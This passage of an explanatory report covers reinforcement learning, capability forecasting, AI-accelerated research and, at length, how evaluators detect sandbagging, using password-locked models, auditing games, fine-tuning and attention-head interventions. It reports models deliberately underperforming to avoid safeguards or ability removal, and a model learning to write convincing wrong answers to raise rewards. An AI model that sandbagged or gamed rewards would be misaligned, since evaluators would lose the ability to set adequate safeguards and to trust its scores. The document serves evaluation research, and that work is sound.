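| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The base model overtook Flow-GRPO between 16 and 32 images, much as base models overtook trained ones in Yue and colleagues' language experiments. It also overtook the three other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and Ying tried. Their own method, QUPO, rewards an image for how much it improves the best of several, as well as for its own score. QUPO stayed ahead of the base model at every number of images tested.

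They explain the reversal by ranking each model's images for a prompt from worst (u = 0) to best (u = 1). If ΔQ(u) is the trained model's advantage at rank u, averaged over prompts, its advantage in a best-of-N comparison is

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Every rank counts equally with one image, but with 128 images nearly all the weight falls on the top few percent. Suppose training raises the score by 0.1 across the lowest 95% of ranks and lowers it by 0.1 across the top 5%. The trained model then scores 0.09 higher than the untrained model with one image, falls behind it at 14 images, and scores almost 0.10 lower at 128.

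The reversal depended on the task. The trained models' lead shrank but did not disappear on text in images, and it stayed about the same on a measure of how much people would like an image.

### Reconciling the November studies

All three studies appeared in November 2026 and found that training helps most when the model gets one attempt. On average, the advantage shrinks as attempts increase. Zhang and Liu and Bhatnagar agree that positions are the exception.

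The studies disagree about whether the base model catches up with or overtakes the trained model when both get more attempts. In Bhatnagar's tests, the trained model still led by 11.8 points when both models had 32 attempts. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Bhatnagar, like Zhang and Liu, used short prompts in the same style as Flow-GRPO's training, while many of Wang and Ying's prompts combine more requirements. On prompts with nine or ten requirements, training hardly changed first-attempt results, and the base model was ahead at 128 attempts. A model could learn to put a dog to the right of a tie and still lose some of its rare successes on longer prompts.

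The studies also score images differently. Zhang and Liu and Bhatnagar counted an image as right or wrong, whereas Wang and Ying gave partial credit, so the base model could win their comparison without fully solving more prompts. In their main results, the same automatic score both selected the best image and judged it. Bhatnagar's findings suggest that this lets errors through, though it isn't clear which model those errors would favour when both get 128 attempts.

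The three studies are also not independent, since they share a base model and, for most of their results, a Flow-GRPO checkpoint. But Bhatnagar found a similar gap between one image from the trained model and the best of 16 on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, and Wang and Ying found the reversal on another, BAGEL. Wang and Ying grouped their main results by the number of requirements in a prompt, not by skill, so their falling average could hide a lasting gain on positions. Grouping the GenEval2 prompts by skill and having people check the selected images would show whether it does.

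## Using the answer in capability forecasts

If a loop only elicits existing abilities, a forecaster can estimate its limit before running it. The limit on the first-attempt score is roughly the base model's coverage, meaning the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Gains should slow as the score approaches that limit. If the loop creates competence, coverage itself rises, so the base model's coverage is a poor estimate of the limit. Progress then depends on whether developers can keep supplying suitable problems, reliable verifiers and compute.

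This rule can overestimate or underestimate a loop's results. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score was still more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts, while Zhang and Liu's image generator did better on spatial relations with one attempt than its base model did with 32. Coverage is therefore an upper limit for a loop that only elicits, but it doesn't predict how quickly the loop will reach that limit. The coverage test should allow at least as many attempts per problem as the loop will make.

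### One forecast worked both ways

Suppose a model solves 30% of 500 held-out problems on the first attempt and 70% within 256 attempts. One round of a self-improvement loop raises the first-attempt score to 42%, which closes 12 of the 40 points between the first-attempt and 256-attempt scores, or 30% of the gap. Assume that each later round also closes 30% of the remaining gap.

In the elicitation forecast, coverage stays at 70%. In the creation forecast, each round also adds five points of coverage, up to 100%, because solving some problems prepares the model for harder ones. The last column adds 12 points per round.

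| Rounds completed | Elicitation | Creation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 54% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 60.3% | 66% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 74.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 95.3% | Over 100% |

After two rounds, the first two forecasts differ by only seven or eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Coverage would separate them after just one round, at 70% in one case and 75% in the other, a difference of 25 problems. Forecasters should therefore repeat the many-attempts test after each round instead of relying on the trend in first-attempt scores.

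A loop that creates competence can also slow down. If suitable problems run out after the third round, coverage stops rising at 85% and the first-attempt score levels off below that. Shrinking gains, like those Strozzi measured, are therefore compatible with both eliciting existing knowledge and creating new competence.

### A model of how gains level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues modelled this levelling off for loops in which a model judges its own answers, in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025). They track two kinds of uncertainty, both measured as negative log probability, so lower is better. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is for a single answer that the model writes. The verifier's, Uᵥ, is for the best of several answers, as chosen by the same model. The gap between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, drives the training:

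dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b

Here t is the number of passes through the data, α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b describe a straight-line approximation of how the driving force E depends on the gap. If the solver improves faster than the verifier, the gap shrinks and the solver's uncertainty approaches a limit exponentially, at the rate k(α − β). The limit is

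Uₛ(∞) = (α·Uᵥ(0) − β·Uₛ(0) + αb/k) / (α − β)

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0, the verifier starts at 0.6, and b is zero. If the verifier never improves, β is zero and the solver's limit is 0.6, the verifier's starting value. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the limit is 0.2. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether the loop also trains its critic, which the self-critique experiments left unsettled. The solver's initial speed is αE in both cases, so early progress is little help in predicting where the loop will stop.

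The same theory covers a loop that gets limited outside help with verification. Sun and colleagues found that the help improved the final result by about the same amount whether it came early or late.

Exponential curves fitted the experiments well, but the equations came from an analogy with potential energy in physics and were not derived from how networks learn. The measure also rewards certainty, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers, as happened in the long majority-vote runs. The equations cannot represent a later decline.

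### Rise and collapse

Scores can also fall steeply during training. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B trained on competitive programming with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, does not compare answers within a group. Its first-attempt score rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A linear forecast from the first 50 steps would have predicted 100% by step 67.

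The pattern from that single run recurred when Lin trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in chains of ten 20-step runs. Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO raised the larger model's average score at the end of a chain from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the score still fell about 17 points from its peak within each run. With REINFORCE, stopping each run soon after the expected peak and starting the next from the best checkpoint raised the score to 22.2%.

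Lin's explanation is that early training sharpens useful behaviour the model already has, while further training narrows the model around patterns that happen to earn rewards. Gains on the training problems also did not carry over to harder ones. This is consistent with training that first elicits existing ability and then damages the model, though first-attempt scores alone can't confirm it.

A collapse limits what a particular training method can reach, but the developer can still keep the checkpoint from the peak. Forecasters should therefore check whether a published score comes from the last checkpoint or the best one.

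### How gains grow with compute

Some much longer runs have been stable enough to predict. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying how scores rise with compute. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

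R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used, and A is the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score is 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 4,000, 54% after 8,000 and about 57% after 16,000. Each of these doublings takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and raises the score by less.

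The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics with their training recipe, ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, and it closely predicted the model's average score on held-out problems up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling A, however, depends on the whole training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision can't have taught the model any mathematics, so a flaw in the training method had caused the lower ceiling. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the score rose. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) also recommends distinguishing between raising a ceiling and approaching it faster.

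The fitted ceiling would be more informative if compared with the base model's coverage on the same problems. A ceiling far below coverage suggests that the method leaves existing ability unused. A ceiling above the base model's coverage over many attempts would be a sign that the method created new competence.

Early data may not reveal a ceiling at all. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run. One was the curve above, and the other was

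R(C) = R₀ + B·log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute. This second curve adds the same number of points with every doubling and has no ceiling. Over those 200 steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable.

The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, using almost twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the curve that has no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Even for mathematics, these results support forecasting only one doubling of compute ahead, because a percentage score can't keep rising by the same amount forever.

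Coverage also changed during training. It fell on most of the mathematics tests, but the mathematics run raised pass@1,024 on BoxNet, a reasoning task, from 34.0% to 51.0%. Cheng and colleagues show that reweighting rare strategies could cause changes in either direction, so higher coverage alone doesn't prove that a strategy is new. Even so, a forecaster who had treated 34% as the ceiling would have set it too low.

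A better base model also changes the forecast. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, strongly predicts the model's first-attempt score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was stronger with more reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues found in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that larger Qwen2.5 models also made better use of the same compute and data. A forecast based on one model's coverage therefore shouldn't be applied to its successor.

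Loss is a limited forecasting tool, which matters because OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to help decide when laboratories should hold back. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. The rounding fix, for example, raised the projected score by nine points but would not have changed the pretraining loss.

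### Mistaking a one-off release for a growth rate

The straight-line forecast of 90% after five rounds rests on a common mistake, the assumption that every round can add as much as the first. The first round released ability that had built up during pretraining, and that gain can't recur in full every round.

Each new base model may have unused ability, but eliciting it every time doesn't sustain the faster growth. Suppose three generations of base models score 30%, 40% and 50%, and from the second generation on, the developer uses a self-improvement loop that adds 20 points to each model's score. The published scores are then 30%, 60% and 70%. Growth appears to jump to 30 points per generation, but the next gain is only 10.

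Increased spending on reinforcement learning can cause a similar one-off rise. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase would bring that to 37.5%, and a second would bring it to 375%. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the developer's whole budget.

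*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, applied this argument to the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The forecast predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly raises the possibility that later models might return to a slower pace after the jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if that model used more compute than the trend would suggest.

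### Taking a weak score as the limit

The opposite mistake is to treat a score from a poor prompt or sampling method as the most a model can do. Karan and Du's low-temperature result shows that such a score can be far below what the model can do without further training.

A weak baseline can also make future progress look too fast, because it understates what the model can already do. In the worked example, suppose a better prompt would have raised the base model's first-attempt score from 30% to 38%, without changing its coverage or helping the trained model. The first round then added four points instead of 12, and closed an eighth of the remaining gap instead of 30%. At that rate, the elicitation forecast for the score after five rounds falls from 63.3% to 53.6%.

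Forecasters should therefore put reasonable effort into prompts, sampling and answer length for the base model, and give the trained model the same effort.

### When a laboratory uses AI for research

The forecasts so far concern a loop that retrains one model. That model's coverage doesn't limit a laboratory that uses AI to do research, because the laboratory can also change the model's design, collect new data, buy more compute and pretrain a successor. Its experiments also produce information that no existing model had. For example, if an AI agent discovered the rounding problem that Khatri and colleagues fixed, the next training run could reach a higher ceiling, even if the old model could never have solved the extra problems that the new one solves.

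The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation without human intervention. AI systems already write code, run experiments and test some of their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

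The most direct evidence about the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

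Other analyses of the data put the rate of progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

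Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's researchers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Like any ordinary test score, the index also doesn't show how much of the progress is elicitation. To find out, someone with access would have to give successive models many attempts at the same problems.

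### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation of METR's result implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause.

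One measured doubling of research speed doesn't establish that another will follow. The next year will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the doubling was a one-off, and about four if the speed doubles again. The distinction between a release and a growth rate therefore applies to research speed too.

Salvaggio makes the sceptical case in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). RLVR improves models most on tasks with answers a program can check. Benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks, so progress on them may not extend to the rest of research. A closed system also needs varied input, or it will keep returning to the same ideas. In an experiment from the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but did badly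 at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches.

This is a strong objection to assuming that research will soon run without people, and METR limits its own estimate to well-specified tasks. But research can speed up considerably before AI can do all of it. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's work ten times as fast, and the other half still takes people as long as before. The work then takes 55% as long overall, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would be at most twofold. A fourfold speed-up would require the other half, which includes the judgement that the agents lacked, to go at least twice as fast.

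Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is less reassuring for sceptics. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September, meaning it could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. However, neither the share of tasks Claude leads nor the amount of code written measures how much research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

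Another sceptical argument is that some algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale, so past progress may have depended partly on growing compute and could slow if AI researchers had to work with a fixed supply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. He accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

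## Using the answer in sandbagging evaluations

Forecasters usually assume that a model's score reflects an honest attempt. Safety evaluators can't assume this, because a model may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs, so a sandbagging model could end up with too few.

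One precaution is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the task and test it again, which researchers call training-based elicitation. Suppose the score rises from 30% to 60%. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have learned the task during the fine-tuning. It may also have already had the ability but failed to show it for another reason, such as an unfamiliar answer format. So even good evidence that training elicited an existing ability doesn't show that the model was sandbagging.

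For a decision about safeguards, a model's score after training often matters more than whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. If anyone can download the weights, and a few training examples raise the score to 60%, the danger is much the same either way. The difference matters more if users can only send prompts, since the right prompt might bring out a hidden ability but is less likely to replace training that taught a new one. It matters most for judging the model's honesty, because a model that hid one ability may be hiding others, so its low scores on other tests would need checking too.

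### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out whether training uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

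On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The password shows that the ability exists, because it brings out good answers without helping with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues apply the same standard to prompts in general. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary doesn't show that the model can translate French. Evaluators have no password to check against when they test an ordinary model.

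In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues later made the hidden abilities harder to recover by strengthening the locks with circuit breaking, a training technique that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. Fine-tuning still recovered hidden abilities, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering failed on these models.

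### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues also ran their own test as a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two password-locked and three honest. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

Both locked models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar did this on many tests, while Oak did it only on security challenges in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden string. The red team also gave some models, including honest ones, odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

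In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, and wrote that it would deploy only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Prompting was especially misleading. The team tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but Cedar's scores rose less than those of some honest models.

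In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, had solved a problem that the audited model struggled with, and trained the audited model on it many times. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the blue team identified it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, though Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have worked. The blue team's final result was two models out of five.

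One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. But the same training also raised scores where a model had nothing to hide:

| Model | Test | Sandbagging on this test? | Gain from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Security challenges | Yes, by 13 points | About 35 points |
| Baobab | Graduate-level science | No | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reasoning | No | 10 points |
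| Oak | Reasoning | No | 7 points |

The password raised Oak's security score by only 13 points, so an evaluator who treated the whole gain from training as hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold. The red team's training had also accidentally lowered Oak's reasoning score by about 8 points, with or without the password, and one demonstration recovered most of that loss.

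Tic-tac-toe shows how much a model can learn from one example. After a single demonstration, most models, honest or not, scored nearly 100%. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves.

The blue team could probably have avoided some of the false alarms by choosing checkpoints on a separate set of questions. Instead, it kept whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test itself, which inflates the gain for every model. The finding that one demonstration is enough rests on two sandbagging models with the same base, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

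### Why most alarms could be false

False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. In this invented example, 5% of models sandbag. Training raises the scores of 95% of the sandbagging models and 30% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 models:

| Result of training | Sandbagging | Honest | Share that are sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | 475 | 2,850 | 14% |
| Score doesn't rise | 25 | 6,650 | 0.4% |

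A higher score raises the probability of sandbagging from 5% to 14%, so it should make the evaluator more suspicious, but six out of seven accusations based on the score would be wrong.

Evaluators could flag only models that gain more than 20 points. If 70% of sandbagging models and 1% of honest ones gain that much, 350 of the 445 flagged models are sandbagging, or about 79%. But evaluators would then miss 150 sandbagging models instead of 25.

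The 0.4% in the second row is reassuring only if training works on nearly all real sandbagging models, which no experiment has established. A model might also resist such training, so a score that stays low can't prove that the model lacks an ability.

Safeguards can be chosen before this arithmetic is done, because all 3,325 models whose scores rose can reach the higher score after a little training, whatever the reason.

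### What would separate the explanations

A large gain is more informative than a small one only when compared with the gains honest models make from the same training. Oak's 35-point gain on security would have stood out against Baobab's 10-point gain on science. The tic-tac-toe gains would not have stood out, because honest models made them too.

How quickly a model improves with training is a limited guide to whether it was hiding an ability. Honest models improved after one demonstration, while Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples. Speed also depends on how the model came to hide the ability. In an experiment with small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later through fine-tuning.

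Excess description length measures speed more precisely, but an honest model with a formatting problem may need as few bits as a sandbagging one. Evaluators also shouldn't equate a reinforcement learning run on one question with one demonstration.

The quality of the demonstrations provides another clue. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama 7B, though not as well as they did with the password. A model can't surpass its teacher just by copying it, so the extra performance probably came from ability the model already had.

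Transfer to untrained tasks produced mixed results in the audit. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its security score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. The training appears to have removed a general habit of underperforming, since a science answer contains no tic-tac-toe moves. But the honest reference model also improved by 10 points on reasoning after training on a programming transcript. Oak, which sandbagged on only one test, showed almost no transfer. Strong transfer is therefore moderate evidence of broad sandbagging, but a lack of transfer does little to rule out sandbagging on a single task.

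Comparing a model with others could help most, provided they are really similar. The blue team put a 95% probability on sandbagging by Yew, though this may overstate what the team believed, because the game's rules rewarded confident verdicts. Yew was the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. These made it look like a larger model, so the team expected higher scores. A better comparison would use models with similar training and starting scores, and give each the same demonstrations.

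None of these measures tests intent directly. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. A model receives harmless data-analysis questions and is told that models with more than ten correct answers will undergo a procedure that removes abilities, and that it already has ten. If the model then fails questions it can normally answer, that is evidence that it is willing to sandbag, though it doesn't show that the model sandbagged on any particular earlier test.

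Successful training doesn't show that a model has become honest either. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, some models sandbagged because their system prompt told them to. Training restored their performance by weakening their general ability to follow system prompts, not by giving them an aversion to sandbagging.

### Why a model's own attempts may not be enough

A self-improvement loop that learns only from a model's own successes may have nothing to learn from if the model is sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues tried a loop called expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties.

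If the model gets 20% of the problems right while holding back, it produces about 128 correct answers, and all 64 training examples can be correct. If it gets 0.1% right, it produces less than one correct answer per round on average, and nearly all 64 examples are wrong. The experiments followed this pattern, in that loops often recovered programming ability but did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics.

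Giving the model many attempts without training has the same problem. A thousand failures show that the model rarely succeeds when it behaves as it does now, but it might do much better if it stopped sandbagging.

An outside demonstration avoids this difficulty by showing the model a correct answer that it wasn't producing, but it might also teach the model something. Compared with training on demonstrations, a gain from training on the model's own attempts is therefore better evidence that the model already had the ability, but the lack of a gain is worse evidence that it didn't.

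Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its abilities with only weaker models as supervisors. An article about the study by The Decoder, an AI news site, gives these results:

| Training | Performance recovered |
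|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same ten problems | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a very weak model | 40% on mathematics |
| The same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning on the ten verified problems failed because the model didn't try the correct answers that training could have reinforced. Training with a weak model as the judge also failed, because the trained model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised its rewards without improving its accuracy.

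Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations got the model to make real attempts again, and reinforcement learning could then improve on them. This combination is useful when nobody can write demonstrations that match the model's full ability. Ryd and colleagues stress that training conditions must match those in real use, or the recovered performance may not carry over.

### Switching off attention heads

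Evaluators can also try to remove the suppression without showing the model any correct answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to the weights often raised sandbagging models' scores before stronger noise lowered them. Ordinary models mostly got worse. Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect. At the best noise level, scores averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they weren't.

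Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried a more targeted change. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly.
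2. Find heads whose outputs vary together from question to question, and sort them into groups.
3. Pick the heads that lose the most links to their own group when the model is sandbagging.
4. Set the output of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt.

Niyigaba and colleagues tested four models with four ways of grouping heads. In all 16 combinations, switching off the chosen heads recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. When the models answered honestly, switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

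The amount of performance recovered varied widely. With five worked examples in the prompt, a sandbagging Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.0% on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and switching off the chosen attention heads raised this to 47.1%. A version that also trained small adjustments to those heads reached 76.8%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations. Its results also varied much less between runs.

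Switching off heads doesn't give a model any correct answers, so a higher score afterwards is good evidence of elicitation. The higher score is weaker evidence of sandbagging, because earlier research found that switching off certain heads can improve ordinary models too. Niyigaba and colleagues compared their results with those of the same models given honest instructions. They would also need to test the method on honest models with poor scores, such as Baobab, to measure how often it gives false alarms.

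Their results also show the risk of relying on one elicitation method. On a password-locked Mistral model, full fine-tuning on a few demonstrations reached only 28.2%, while putting five examples in the prompt reached 57.8%. On a circuit-broken version, the order reversed: fine-tuning reached 58.4% and the prompt 26.8%. Fine-tuning may have done so much worse than in Taylor and colleagues' audit because the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so each answer carried little information.

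Methods like this require access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with such access can already use fine-tuning. These methods are therefore mainly useful as a second test, with different weaknesses from fine-tuning.

### What Anthropic's documents ask for

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk from a model is low, without specifying in advance which evaluations will show that it has crossed a danger threshold. For models in a position to carry out serious sabotage, the policy expects the argument to draw on several kinds of evidence, probably including assessments showing that the models lack the ability. Its recommendations for the individual thresholds don't prescribe fine-tuning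 or any other elicitation method.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a separate chapter on capability assessment. The 2026 version has no chapter with that title, but it adds public risk reports and external review. This leaves reviewers to ask how hard the developer tried to raise a low score. The policy addresses part of this problem by calling for very high standards of evidence once AI can automate research, because AI systems may have manipulated much of what the developer relies on.

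Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their Llama 7B result suggests that weaker demonstrations may recover only part of what a model can do, so a low score after such training is less reassuring than it seems.

Evaluations can cause concern for reasons other than low scores. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

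A developer can also lower a model's performance without telling the people who test it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with some requests about developing frontier AI, without showing users when it did so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company reversed the decision within 48 hours. Anthropic had expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) confirms that an earlier version of the card described the original safeguards. An outside evaluator who tested the model on AI research in those two days could have mistaken the developer's intervention for sandbagging by the model.

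### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before testing, set the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. Ask the developer whether any filter, hidden prompt or other safeguard could lower the results.
2. Test the model with several reasonable prompts, including some with worked examples, and record the best score.
3. Fine-tune a copy on one correct demonstration, then on more, and choose the checkpoint using questions that aren't in the final test. If only weak demonstrations are available, follow them with reinforcement learning.
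4. If any of these scores reaches the trigger, apply the safeguards without waiting for an explanation. If none does, report the best score as a lower bound on what the model can do.
5. Give the same training to honest models with similar histories and starting scores. Investigate possible sandbagging if the audited model gains much more than they do.
6. Before concluding that the model was sandbagging, look for evidence of intent, such as deliberate errors in its reasoning or lower scores when it believes that high ones have consequences. State the base rate and false-alarm rate behind the conclusion.
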